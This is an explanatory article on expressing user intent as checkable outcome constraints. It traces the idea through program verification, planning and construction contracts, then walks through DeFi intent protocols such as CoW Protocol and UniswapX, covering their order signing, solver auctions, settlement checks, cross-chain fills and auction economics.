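# Stating user intent as checkable outcome constraints rather than as instructions

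## What does it mean to state an outcome instead of an instruction?

An outcome constraint is a condition that the end result of a task must satisfy, whatever steps lead to it, written so that someone can check it. An instruction states the steps themselves, in order. People who delegate work use both, usually mixed together. Decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning trading and lending services that run as programs on a blockchain, offers an unusually clean case of the outcome form. Users sign a condition on the result of a trade, strangers compete to meet it, and a program checks the result before any money moves. (A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central owner.)

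A manager in Paris who needs to spend Monday night in Lyon could tell an assistant to buy a seat on the 17:04 train, reserve a single room at the hotel opposite the station, and pay for both with the company card. Or the manager could state the outcome: "By noon on Friday, I must have a ticket that gets me to Lyon before 21:00 on Monday and a room for that night within a kilometre of the station, for at most €300 in total." If the 17:04 has sold out, an assistant following the instructions has to ask what to do, while one given the outcome can book a later train that meets the constraint without asking. But that assistant may also book a room above a nightclub, because the constraint doesn't rule it out.

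The manager is the principal, the person the work is for. The assistant is the solver, who finds and carries out the actions. The checker is whoever compares the bookings with the condition, which in an office is probably the manager too. In DeFi, the principal is a user, the solver is usually a trading firm's software, and the checker is a program that neither can alter during the trade.

### The definition, and the same thing in symbols

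By mid-2023, "intents" had become a dominant topic among developers on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. *Intent-Based Architecture and Their Risks* (Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn, 2023), an essay for the crypto investment firm Paradigm, gives the definition that fits best here. An ordinary transaction is a signed message that allows the network to follow exactly one computational path from a given state of the ledger, while an intent is a signed message that allows any path satisfying certain constraints. A transaction is therefore an intent that allows only one path. The essay's simplest example of an intent is a limit order, in which 100 X may leave my account if I receive at least 200 Y. *SoK* (Stouka, McMenamin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protocols that promise users early confirmation, describes an intent as containing a predicate, a true-or-false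 test that defines when the user permits the funds to move.

Write s for the state of the world before the work starts and s′ for the state afterwards. An outcome constraint is a predicate C(s, s′) that must come out true. For the limit order, with X(s) and Y(s) standing for the user's balances in state s:

C(s, s′) is true when X(s′) ≥ X(s) − 100 and Y(s′) ≥ Y(s) + 200.

The solver searches for a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₖ that leads from state s to some state s′ where the constraint C holds. The checker evaluates C on s and s′ without using the actions. The intent permits every s′ that makes C true, and a transaction narrows that set to one state.

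Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, use nearly the same notation, except that each constraint is a predicate on the end state alone. The two-state version suits trades better, because "at least 200 more than before" compares two balances. Their central requirement, solver faithfulness, is that the solver's sequence, run from the current state, must reach a state in which every constraint is true. They class this as a goal that protocol logic alone cannot enforce, because it depends on the solver's incentives. That seems true of only half the requirement. A checker with a veto can guarantee that no s′ violating C takes effect, but someone has to pay solvers to produce a good s′, because the checker cannot make them do it.

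### Finding and checking

Stating an outcome is attractive because checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. To check a completed sudoku, a person confirms that each of its 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed digits haven't changed. That takes a few minutes, while filling in a hard grid can take an hour of trial and error. Similarly, one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 equals 8,051, but someone who starts from 8,051 and tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find those factors. The gap becomes enormously wider as the numbers grow.

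In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare considers a deliberately slow program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. When it stops, the quotient q and remainder r must satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. To divide 1,000,003 by 7, the program subtracts 142,857 times and is left with 4. Checking the result takes one multiplication, one addition and two comparisons. The same check would work for a much faster program or for division done by hand.

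So a principal who can easily check whether a result satisfies C does not have to trust the solver or understand its method, at least with respect to C. But many conditions are hard to check. If the assistant reports that €280 is the lowest possible price for the Lyon trip, the manager would have to search the trains and hotels again to confirm it, which is the work the manager wanted to hand over.

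### Constraints, objectives and conditions on the steps

"At most €300" is a constraint, which a given pair of bookings either meets or fails. "As cheap as possible" is an objective, which ranks results without setting a threshold for success. People often want both, but checking them takes different information. A checker can test "at least 200 Y" by reading a balance, whereas testing "as much Y as possible" requires comparing the result with the other trades that could have been made.

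One way around this is to narrow the objective until it becomes a constraint. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn list an intent of the form "only use the best price", which a solver fulfils by proving that it compared several venues and took the best path among them, though the proof covers only those venues. Intent protocols such as CoW Protocol and UniswapX rely on competition between solvers to improve results beyond the minimum. A draft message format in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) has a mandatory field for constraints and a separate, optional field for preferences.

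Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions, had already built the distinction into a formal language. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposes a language in which every valid plan must meet the hard constraints but may violate preferences, each of which carries a penalty that the user sets. In one example, three preferences carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the preferences worth 10 and 1 scores 11, and a plan that violates those worth 5 and 1 scores 6. Both plans are valid, but the second is better because it has the lower score. Adding up a given plan's penalties is easy, but it is harder to prove that no plan scores below 6.

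The condition C(s, s′) compares only the starting state s with the final state s′, but people sometimes also care about what happens in between. *Beyond Classical Planning* (Baier, Fritz and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of a traveller who may want the flight booked before the hotel, or may want the bank account never to fall below $100. Two assistants can deliver the same bookings and the same final balance even if one of them overdrew the account and later topped it up. A checker who sees only s and s′ cannot tell them apart. Gerevini and Long handle such cases with operators like "always", "sometime" and "at most once", which they evaluate over the whole sequence of states.

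Baier and colleagues turn a condition on the steps back into a condition on the end state by adding a record of the relevant history to the state. For the bank account, the record could be a flag that starts as "never below $100" and flips permanently the first time the balance drops below that amount. The end-state condition is that the flag has not flipped. This works perfectly in a planning program, because the program maintains the flag. Elsewhere, somebody has to keep a log of the history, and the check is only as reliable as that log. DeFi intents can also contain conditions on the steps. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn's examples include a delegation that allows a solver to deal only with certain accounts, in ways the user has authorised beforehand.

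### Older versions of the idea

In programming, the idea of stating an outcome goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper. Its notation P{Q}R means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. Programmers now call R a postcondition. Hoare concluded that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness, and intent protocols later built a market on this principle. He also acknowledged two gaps. P{Q}R does not guarantee that Q ever finishes, and the rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, meaning changes elsewhere that the assertions leave out.

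Planning research took the same step for robots a year later. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver whose goals were logical formulas. They expressed "push a box to place b" as the claim that there exists some u such that u is a box and u is at b. Any box at b satisfies this goal, whatever route it took. An earlier system by Green had combined the search for actions and the test of the goal in one large proof, which Nilsson and Fikes considered grossly inefficient. They separated the solver from the checker, using a search procedure to propose new states and a theorem prover to decide whether a given state met the goal. The frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged, also appears in the paper.

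Construction contracts have long distinguished outcomes from instructions, and courts have decided who pays when the work fails. The National Academies' *Strategies for Implementing Performance Specifications*, a guide for project managers in the United States, illustrates the distinction with concrete piles for a bridge. A performance specification requires the contractor to drive the piles to a tip elevation of −55 feet and a bearing capacity of 650 tons. A design specification dictates the method, and a mixed specification states the required result along with details of the method, such as the size of the hammer. Under the Spearin doctrine, a rule of US construction law, an owner who dictates the method implicitly warrants that it will work, and the contractor gets extra time and money if it doesn't. A contractor who accepts a pure performance specification must reach the result regardless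 of cost. One firm promised a power plant that the opacity of its emissions would stay at or below 20%. When the firm failed, it argued that continuous compliance was impossible, but the court held it to its warranty.

When a specification mixes outcomes with instructions, disputes over it generally go against the owner. The US Army once required a builder to lift a hangar's canopy doors from three points, and faced a claim when three proved inadequate. The Army argued that its drawings had told the builder to verify the details, but the appeals board treated the three points as a defective design specification and rejected the disclaimer. Stating an outcome therefore moves risk from the principal to the solver, and each step the principal adds tends to move some of it back. The revised US federal purchasing rules on describing an agency's needs put more emphasis on performance-based requirements,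 according to *FAR Part 11*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. The *FAR Overhaul* also lets agencies state performance levels as targets instead of minimums, which replaces a constraint with an objective.

Network engineers adopted the term "intent" independently of DeFi. *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), written for an internet research group, defines intent as goals and outcomes that an operator declares without specifying how to achieve them. This excludes "Configure a VPN with a tunnel from A to B over path P", which specifies the method, but includes a request to maximise use of the network unless service levels have fallen 20% or more below their historical average. The second request combines an objective with a constraint. Clemm and colleagues also accept a request to collect data whenever latency shows "significant" fluctuations,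 and they consider the vagueness of "significant" an advantage. An outcome constraint would need to replace that word with a number, or at least name who decides what is significant.

In *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), "intent" instead means a proposed action, such as sending a web request, which a supervising program allows, denies or escalates before it happens. This is nearly the opposite of the DeFi meaning, because the supervisor checks the action rather than its result. *OmniIntent* (2026) argues that current blockchain intent frameworks lack formal semantics and any mechanism for validating constraints, so a user has no general assurance that the condition in the message is well formed.

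### The blockchain terms

A token, such as X or Y above, is a unit of value whose ownership the ledger records. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain, with its own data, that people run by sending it transactions. Ethereum executes each transaction atomically, so either all of its steps take effect or none do. A contract acting as the checker can therefore let a solver do almost anything in the middle of a transaction, evaluate C at the end, and cancel the whole sequence if C is false, leaving the user with the original tokens. An assistant who has paid for a non-refundable hotel room cannot undo the payment in this way.

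Many trades go through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades with anyone at a price it computes from those reserves. Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 10,000 X and 21,000 Y, so one X is worth 2.1 Y. A common rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant, here at 210 million. If a user sells 100 X, the X reserve rises to 10,100, so the Y reserve must fall to about 20,792 and the user receives about 207.9 Y. At the starting price, the user would have received 210 Y. The difference is price impact, the amount by which a trade worsens its own price.

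If someone else sells 100 X to the pool a moment earlier, the user gets only 203.8 Y instead of the expected 207.9. This shortfall is called slippage. Traders guard against it with a slippage limit, which cancels the trade if they would receive less than some minimum, say 200 Y. An ordinary swap therefore already combines an instruction with a small outcome constraint. The transaction can execute in only one way from a given state, but the user signs it before knowing what that state will be.

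Whoever assembles the next block of transactions can influence the outcome by choosing their order and inserting trades of their own. The profit available from doing this is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Stouka and colleagues describe the standard method, sandwiching, in which the block's proposer places one trade before the user's and the reverse trade after it. In the pool above, an attacker who first sells about 197 X reduces the amount the user receives to 200 Y, then buys X back and ends up with roughly 3.8 X more than they started with. The user has still paid 100 X and received 200 Y, so C(s, s′) is true. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn attribute most of the harm that MEV does to users to this kind of freedom, and they expect intents to need more careful design because they grant more of it.

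## How does an intent protocol turn a signed constraint into a trade?

A slippage limit doesn't stop a sandwich attack, because the trader publishes the exact trade in advance and an attacker can place other trades around it. Intent protocols keep the limit but don't require the trader to publish an exact trade. *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* (Canidio and Henneke, 2024) describes the signed message as a partial transaction, which names the assets to sell and buy but not the route. An auction decides which solver chooses the route.

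CoW Protocol has run such auctions since 2021. CoW DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs it, publishes the contracts and rules in enough detail to follow one order from start to finish. In this invented example, a user holds 10 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, and will sell it for at least 24,000 USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for one US dollar.

### From a quote to a signed minimum

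The user first asks for a price. CoW's order book, an ordinary database with a web interface, sends the request to several solvers, simulates their answers and returns the best one, according to MetaLamp's *CoW Protocol Batch Auctions*. Suppose ETH trades at 2,425 USDC, so 10 ETH is worth 24,250 USDC. The network cost of 0.002 ETH reduces this by 4.85 USDC, and a protocol fee of 0.02% reduces it by about the same amount, leaving a quote of 24,240.30 USDC.

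The price may move before the trade happens, so the user also chooses a slippage tolerance. A 1% tolerance subtracts another 242.40, leaving 23,997.90. CoW DAO's *CoW Protocol Documentation* explains that this last figure goes into the signed order and is the only one the protocol guarantees. The user in the example rounds it up to 24,000. Even a "market order" on CoW is a limit order, with its limit set close to or below the current price.

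CoW DAO's *GPv2Settlement* lists the twelve fields that the user then signs:

| Field | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| sellToken, buyToken | WETH, USDC | The two assets |
| sellAmount | 10 WETH | The amount the user gives up |
| buyAmount | 24,000 USDC | The least the user will accept |
| kind | sell | Fixes the sell amount and makes the buy amount a minimum |
| receiver | The user's own address | Where the proceeds go |
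| validTo | 30 minutes from now | When the order expires |
| partiallyFillable | false | All 10 WETH or nothing ("fill-or-kill") |
| feeAmount | 0 | A separate fee, in the token sold |
| sellTokenBalance, buyTokenBalance | erc20 | Which kind of account balance to use |
| appData | A short code standing for a longer document | Extra information |

The contract reads order amounts in each token's smallest unit, which varies by token. A sample order in Mintlify's *Order types* sells 1 WETH for at least 3,500 USDC. WETH is ETH wrapped in a contract so that it follows ERC-20, the common standard for tokens on Ethereum. In the order, 1 WETH is 1 followed by 18 zeros, and 3,500 USDC is 3,500,000,000. People rarely type these numbers themselves, but any program that builds orders must convert the amounts correctly.

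The result is the limit order described earlier with an expiry time added, and it doesn't specify a route. CoW's Felix Leupold expressed the user's view as "I don't care exactly how it is executed" in the Blockworks article *CoW Swap seeks to solve the MEV problem in decentralized trading*.

The appData field is an exception. The signature covers it, so nobody can alter it, but the settlement contract does not enforce the requests in it. Users can put "hooks" there, actions to perform before or after the swap, such as withdrawing tokens from another service just in time to sell them. They can also name a lender for a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within one transaction. CoW DAO describes the flash-loan entry as a hint, and the solver may do something else.

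The minimum doesn't have to be a fixed number either. Suppose a DAO votes on whether to sell 10,000 ETH from its treasury. Voting takes days, and by the time it ends, any fixed minimum may be far too low or impossible to meet. An order type called Milkman replaces the number with a price feed, a program that reports a market price when the trade executes. This keeps the minimum current, but if the feed's price is wrong, the minimum will be wrong too.

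### The spending permission

Signing the order doesn't move any tokens. Under the ERC-20 standard, a contract can take tokens from someone's account only if the owner has approved it, and only up to a stated allowance. So before selling WETH for the first time, the user approves one of CoW's contracts to withdraw it, and which contract they approve matters a good deal.

Solvers need to trade anywhere, so the settlement contract lets them include "interactions", which are calls to other contracts on the blockchain. If users approved the settlement contract to spend their tokens, a dishonest solver could include an interaction that transfers a user's WETH to the solver. The token contract would allow the transfer because the request came from an approved spender. CoW DAO's *GPv2VaultRelayer* describes the fix. Users approve a separate contract, the vault relayer, which accepts calls only from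 the settlement contract and can send tokens only to the settlement contract. The settlement contract rejects any interaction addressed to the relayer, and calls the relayer only as part of a trade that respects a signed order.

A user could therefore approve 100 WETH, sign an order for 10, and have only 10 at risk, because the allowance only determines which program may take the money, while the signed order sets the terms. Delegation elsewhere often grants access and sets the terms in one step, as when someone hands over a company card and verbally asks the holder to spend at most €300.

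### Bids and the choice of winners

The signed order now waits in the order book, off the blockchain, where placing or cancelling it costs nothing. According to Mintlify's *System Overview*, a coordinating program called the autopilot gathers the open orders into a new auction every 12 to 15 seconds or so and sends them to the solvers. Canidio and Henneke put the usual number of solvers in trade-intent auctions at 10 to 25, but three are enough for the example:

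- Solver A would sell all 10 WETH in one liquidity pool, and bids 24,180 USDC.
- Solver B would split the sale between two pools to reduce its price impact, and bids 24,310.
- Solver C would buy the WETH for its own inventory, and bids 24,265.

All three meet the constraint. Solver B wins, and the surplus is 24,310 − 24,000 = 310 USDC. CoW DAO's *Definitions* measures surplus from the limit price, but elsewhere the organisation describes it as an improvement on the quote, which here would be only about 70 USDC. The choice matters when reading claims about surplus, because under the first measure the same trade would have shown a surplus of 810 USDC if the user had signed a minimum of 23,500.

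Solvers can also bid on several orders at once. This pays when two users want opposite trades, which CoW calls a coincidence of wants, since they can swap with each other and avoid the fees of a pool. Suppose a second user is offering 12,155 USDC for ETH, and the best bid on that order alone is 4.985 ETH. Two solvers make joint bids:

| Bid | First user receives | Second user receives |
|---|---|---|
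| Best separate bids | 24,310 USDC | 4.985 ETH |
| Joint bid 1 | 24,290 USDC | 5.020 ETH |
| Joint bid 2 | 24,330 USDC | 4.995 ETH |

At about 2,430 USDC per ETH, joint bid 1 adds about 65 USDC to the total and joint bid 2 adds only 44. But joint bid 1 leaves the first user 20 USDC worse off than a separate sale would. Under the rule in CoW DAO's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction*, the protocol rejects any joint bid that gives an order less than an available separate bid would. It then picks the combination of remaining bids with the most surplus, which here is joint bid 2.

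CoW used to pick a single solver to settle each whole batch. In the summer of 2025, it began replacing that system with the auction that Canidio and Henneke, who both work for CoW, had proposed. One auction can now have several winners, each settling different orders. CoW DAO's *Flow of an order* also describes a fast path, in which an order settles right after the user places it. The user's signed minimum still applies, but solvers don't compete for the order.

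No contract on the blockchain checks that the best bid won. If the autopilot ignored solver B and chose solver A, the user would receive 24,180 USDC and every check on the blockchain would still pass. Pod Network's *CowSwap Solver Auctions* describes the autopilot as a centralised service that the CoW DAO team operates, and Pod is working with CoW to move the auction onto Pod's network. The problem extends beyond CoW. Mounir Benchemled, who founded the trading service Velora, told Blockworks that in such auctions the user generally sends a signed order to the protocol's own server, which selects the winner.

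### Settlement

Solver B now sends one transaction to the settlement contract. It contains the user's order and signature, a list of prices, and the interactions that make up solver B's route. The contract runs four tests:

1. The signature matches the user's address.
2. The order has not expired.
3. Nobody has filled it before.
4. The price is at least as good as the limit.

Solver B submits a price of 2,431 for WETH and 1 for USDC. For the fourth test, the contract compares 10 × 2,431 = 24,310 with 24,000 × 1 = 24,000, and the order passes. At a WETH price of 2,399, the first product would be 23,990 and the contract would reject the trade.

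After the tests, the relayer pulls 10 WETH from the user into the settlement contract. The interactions sell it in the two pools, and the contract pays 24,310 USDC to the user. Because Ethereum executes transactions atomically, a failure at any point undoes every step. If one pool's price has dropped and the contract can't cover the payment, the user still has the 10 WETH, and the solver bears the cost of the failed attempt.

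These tests protect the user much better than they protect the protocol. The settlement contract holds fees from earlier trades, and a solver who can make it call any other contract could steal them. CoW therefore lets only approved solvers call the settlement function, and requires each to post a bond first. CoW DAO's *Core* notes that the organisation can change the list of approved solvers, but that nobody can upgrade the settlement contract or the relayer. The organisation can therefore add solvers without changing the checks that protect users.

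The third test depends on a running record of how much of each order solvers have filled. CoW DAO warns that the test doesn't limit fills in the unusual case where a user signs an order to sell 0 tokens for at least 0 tokens, allows partial fills and attaches a fee. No number of fills uses up an amount of zero, so a solver could execute the order repeatedly within the contract's rules, collecting the fee each time until the account was empty.

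Another known problem affects wallets that are themselves smart contracts. With some of them, a signature the owner makes for one wallet is also valid for a second wallet with the same owner. CoW's contract can confirm that the signature is valid but not which wallet the owner meant. In both cases the test is exact, but it checks something slightly different from what the user would have assumed.

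### Letting the price fall until someone accepts

UniswapX, from the company behind the Uniswap exchange, and Fusion, from the trading service 1inch, use a Dutch auction, in which the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts. In the general form that Renieri describes in a doctoral thesis, the price falls towards a reserve price, and the auction ends there if nobody has accepted.

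For the same 10 ETH, the order might ask for 24,400 USDC at first and drop by 4 USDC a second, reaching the minimum of 24,000 after 100 seconds. At t seconds, then, a solver must deliver:

P(t) = 24,400 − 4t, for t between 0 and 100.

UniswapX calls solvers fillers, and 1inch calls them resolvers. A filler who can obtain 24,310 USDC for the ETH makes no profit by accepting at 22.5 seconds, when the requirement is also 24,310. At 30 seconds the requirement is 24,280, so the filler would keep 30 USDC. Waiting another five seconds would raise that to 50, unless a rival accepts first. If a filler accepts at 30 seconds, the user receives 24,280 USDC, which is 280 more than the minimum.

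The contract still checks a minimum amount, but that minimum falls over time and, for most of the auction, is above the lowest amount the user would accept. This gives the user some protection that doesn't depend on a server choosing fairly between sealed bids. But somebody has to choose the starting price and how fast it falls. If the price starts too low, the first filler takes the order immediately and keeps the difference, and if it starts too high, the user has to wait while the market moves.

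CoW's solvers see many orders together and can bid on them jointly. UniswapX and Fusion auction each order separately, so users don't have to wait for a batch, but the auction itself doesn't match users who could trade with each other.

As of early 2024, UniswapX also had a fallback, described in *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). The winning filler had a fixed time to deliver. If it failed, the protocol penalised it and sent the trade to an ordinary liquidity pool, so the user was not left waiting.

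### When the two halves are on different blockchains

Suppose the user's 10 WETH is on Ethereum but the user wants the USDC on Arbitrum, a separate network that runs Ethereum-style programs more cheaply. No single transaction covers both, so no contract can cancel the first half when the second fails. Cross-chain protocols get around this by having the solver pay first:

1. The user signs an order and a contract on Ethereum locks the 10 WETH.
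2. A solver sends, say, 24,150 USDC of its own money to the user on Arbitrum, through a contract there that records the payment.
3. Proof of that payment travels back to Ethereum.
4. The Ethereum contract releases the 10 WETH to the solver.

If no solver pays before the deadline, the user gets the WETH back. The lock, deadline and refund together serve the same purpose as atomic reversal, but more slowly. The user's money may be locked for the whole period without a trade taking place.

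In 2024, developers from Uniswap Labs and the cross-chain protocol Across proposed ERC-7683, a common format for such orders. Before that, each protocol had its own format, and a solver had to write new software for each one. The proposal defines an "origin settler", the contract that takes the user's tokens, and a "destination settler", the contract through which the solver pays. It also defines a standard order summary that lists the most the solver will have to spend, the least it will receive, and the calls it must make on the other chain. A solver can read that summary without knowing the protocol's details.

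ERC-7683 does not specify how to confirm on the origin chain that the solver has paid, so each protocol has its own method. Aori, for instance, uses a contract on each chain and connects them through LayerZero, a service that carries messages between blockchains. Its orders go from "active" to "filled" when the solver pays, and to "settled" only once the solver can claim the deposit. Across uses an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to a contract. Someone posts a claim about which payments took place, and the claim stands unless somebody disputes it within a set time.

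On one chain, the contract evaluates C(s, s′) on balances it can read, but across two chains it evaluates C(s, m), where m is a message about the other chain. If the contract accepts a false message, it hands over the user's WETH although no USDC arrived. If a true message gets lost, the solver has paid 24,150 USDC and can't collect the WETH. Even when everything works, the solver has to wait for repayment until the proof arrives, and solvers presumably offer a slightly worse price to cover that wait.

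Open formats also let more people see orders. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, points out that solvers can see intents by default, including the assets, amounts and deadlines. It calls unencrypted orders from ordinary users a clear opening for front-running, which means trading ahead of an order one has seen. It advises avoiding the cross-chain method when a trade on one chain would do.

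### What the check can establish

Chitra and colleagues compare two intents that look alike. In the first, a user wants to convert one token into as much of another as possible. In the second, the user wants to move a token to another blockchain only if its price variance, measured on a preset list of venues, is below a threshold. They point out that a validator, one of the computers that confirm transactions, can check afterwards whether the second intent was met, but not the first.

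For the variance condition, the validator needs only the recorded prices and some arithmetic. Suppose the price changed by 0.2%, −0.1%, 0.3%, −0.4% and 0% over five intervals. The average change is zero, so the variance is the average of the squares:

(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0) / 5 = 0.06.

If the user's threshold was 0.1, the condition holds, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the sum. To check the maximum-output intent, the validator would have to know that no one could have delivered more, including trading firms that hold private inventory and exchanges that keep their order books off the blockchain. If a fourth firm would have paid 24,400 USDC for the 10 ETH but its server was down for a minute, the blockchain would have no record of that offer.

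The variance condition is checkable because its list of venues is closed. The same is true of the "best price" intents mentioned earlier, which compare only named venues. CoW has a similar benchmark, EBBO, which it enforces outside the settlement contract. But a checkable condition may still be easy to manipulate. If a listed venue has little trading, someone with enough money can move its price, and every validator's check will then be correct but based on a misleading price.

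The settlement contract enforces a minimum price, not the best price. CoW DAO guarantees that nobody can move the user's funds except to settle an order the user authorised, that each trade happens at the limit price or better, and that nobody can trade a completed order again. Its description of the order flow goes further, saying that competition ensures users "always receive the best prices", but that depends on how solvers behave, and no contract checks it. In the worked example, the contract secured 24,000 USDC. The other 310 USDC depended on solver B trying to outbid solver C and on the winner being chosen honestly.

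### Intents for things other than trades

The definition of an intent does not restrict it to swapping tokens, and two projects set out to support intents in general. The first was Anoma. According to Chitra and colleagues, the idea of blockchain intents began there as a way to carry out transactions across several chains.

On Anoma, an intent is a transaction that doesn't yet balance. Suppose one person has a Friday concert ticket and wants a Saturday one. A second has a Saturday ticket and wants 60 USDC. A third has 60 USDC and wants a Friday ticket. No two of them can trade, but a solver can combine all three intents so that each item goes to the person who wants it. The network then checks that the combined transaction balances and meets each person's conditions.

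Essential went further in separating the result from the steps. Developers write constraints in a language called Pint. A solver proposes new values for the data on the blockchain, and the network tests those values against the constraints instead of running instructions to produce them. This is almost exactly the check C(s, s′) from the first section, applied to the whole ledger.

In March 2024, Chitra and colleagues wrote that Anoma, Essential and a similar project called SUAVE had no formal guarantees, and that nobody had studied their participants' incentives. Essential raised $11 million that year and Anoma issued its token, XAN, in September 2025, but neither event shows that people use these systems. Almost everything known about how intents work with real money comes from trading.

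A plausible reason is that in a token sale, one number ranks the bids, everyone can roughly estimate a sensible minimum from market prices, and the blockchain can undo a failed attempt. With the concert tickets, a solver who finds two possible rings has no obvious way to tell which is better, because the three people want different things. CoW has a mild version of this problem whenever it compares joint bids, although every asset there has a market price.

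### How much money passes through these systems

In September 2025, on Ethereum alone, CoW Protocol handled $11.2 billion of trades, 1inch Fusion $1.8 billion and UniswapX $650 million, by Canidio and Henneke's count, which gives CoW about 82% of the combined volume. Chitra and colleagues put CoW's total volume from its start in 2021 to early 2024 at just over $30 billion, so CoW handled more than a third of that amount in one month of 2025. CoW's users on Ethereum trade roughly 2,000 assets, and the five most popular pairs make up about 35% of the volume.

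Decentralised exchanges traded $52.4 billion in one week of November 2026, including $12.4 billion on Ethereum, according to EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* (2026). The three intent protocols averaged about $3.2 billion a week in September 2025. The figures are more than a year apart, and they overlap because solvers often fill intents by trading on those same exchanges. Still, intents are a substantial part of trading on Ethereum.

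CoW is now trying the method on Solana, a faster blockchain with its own trading services. The Defiant's *CoW Swap Expands to Solana With NEAR Intents Backend Support* reports that CoW first reached Solana with help from another intent system, NEAR Intents. On November 17, 2026, CoW opened an alpha version for trades that begin and end on Solana. The alpha handles only USDC and a wrapped version of SOL, Solana's own currency, according to Thompson (2026), in *CoW Swap launches intent-based trading on Solana*. More than 30 solvers can compete to fill an order, and an order that none of them fills expires without leaving a failed transaction.

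CoW DAO is waiving its volume fee on Solana for at least the first year. According to NewsBTC's *CoW Swap Adds Native Solana Trading With Solver Auctions* (2026), the waiver doesn't remove the other costs of a trade, and the design doesn't guarantee the best price. CoW faces strong competition from Jupiter, the largest of the services that search Solana's exchanges for a good route. Jupiter handled $18 billion in October 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Dflow Reaches Record 23% Share of Solana Aggregator Volume* (2026). That was its smallest month in two years, but still well above CoW's Ethereum volume in September 2025.

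## Who keeps the gap between an acceptable outcome and the best one?

In the example trade of 10 ETH, the settlement contract would have accepted any payment of at least 24,000 USDC, and solver B paid 24,310. That bid alone doesn't show how much solver B could get for the ETH. If its two pools paid 24,340, solver B kept 30 USDC and every check still passed. An outcome constraint leaves a range of acceptable results, and competition between solvers largely determines where in that range the user ends up. The protocol also takes a share through its fees.

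### Why a solver bids less than it can deliver

Suppose the protocol pays solvers nothing, so the winner's only income is the difference between what it obtains and what it promised the user. This is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and delivers exactly what it bid. Chitra and colleagues analyse UniswapX's Dutch auctions as first-price auctions too, because deciding how far to let a price fall before accepting is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid. A solver that bids everything it can obtain earns nothing, so it has reason to bid less, which economists call bid shading. A lower bid earns more if it wins but is more likely to lose.

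To see how much a solver shades, put the payment on a scale from 0 (the 24,000 minimum) to 1 (24,400). Each of n solvers can obtain some value v, which only that solver knows and which is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Suppose the rivals all bid (n − 1)/n of their values. A bid of b then beats one rival with probability nb/(n − 1), and beats all n − 1 of them with that probability raised to the power n − 1. The solver's expected profit is (v − b) times its chance of winning, so it chooses b to maximise (v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

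(n − 1)(v − b) = b, so b = (n − 1)v / n.

This example assumes n competing solvers, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If all the others offer the user (n − 1)/n of their value, a solver does best by doing the same. The highest value averages n/(n + 1), and the winner passes on (n − 1)/n of it, so the user receives (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average.

| Solvers | Best value available | User receives | Winner keeps | User's payment in the example |
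|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 24,133 USDC |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 24,267 USDC |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 24,327 USDC |

More solvers help the user because the best of ten solutions tends to be better than the best of two, and the winner passes on nine tenths of its value instead of half. Bids for MEV opportunities, a neighbouring market, offer a rough comparison. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis that observed bids at 0.889 of the opportunity's value, which matches the formula's prediction for nine bidders.

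The signed minimum also affects the bids. Write F for the probability that a solver's value is below a given level, and r for the lowest bid that can win. Chitra and colleagues' general formula is then:

b = v − ∫ᵣᵛ F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx / F(v)ⁿ⁻¹.

A solver that can obtain 24,320 USDC and faces one rival bids 24,160 when the user's minimum is 24,000. If the user had signed a minimum of 24,200 instead, it would bid about 24,222. A tighter constraint can therefore make up for weak competition, but in this example there is a one-in-four chance that neither solver can reach 24,200 and the order goes unfilled. In the original model, r is the price on a public exchange, which raises bids in the same way but lets the user trade there if no solver offers more.

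### When more solvers make the user worse off

The table treats the number of solvers as given, but firms have to pay for software, staff and inventory before they can bid. Chitra and colleagues suppose that n firms could enter, each with its own set-up cost, some of them close to zero. The firms with the lowest set-up costs enter first. In suitable units, if k firms have entered, the last of them has a cost of about k/n, and it entered only because it expected to earn that much.

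Expected earnings depend on how the solvers' prices vary. If prices follow an exponential distribution, there is always some chance of an exceptionally good one, and the winner's average lead over the runner-up stays the same however many firms compete. When k firms compete, each wins one auction in k, so its expected profit is proportional to 1/k. Setting k/n equal to 1/k gives k = √n. Uniform prices have a ceiling, so the best ones bunch together as more firms enter, and the winner's lead shrinks. Expected profit then falls as 1/k², and the number of entrants grows only as the cube root of n. With 100 potential solvers, about 10 enter in the exponential case and 5 in the uniform case.

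In the model, the user can also do poorly even when every firm enters. Chitra and colleagues try a distribution so prone to extreme values that its average is infinite. All n firms enter, each hoping for an enormous profit. But the best price is usually far better than the second best, so the winner can offer the user much less than the best price, and the user's share of it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

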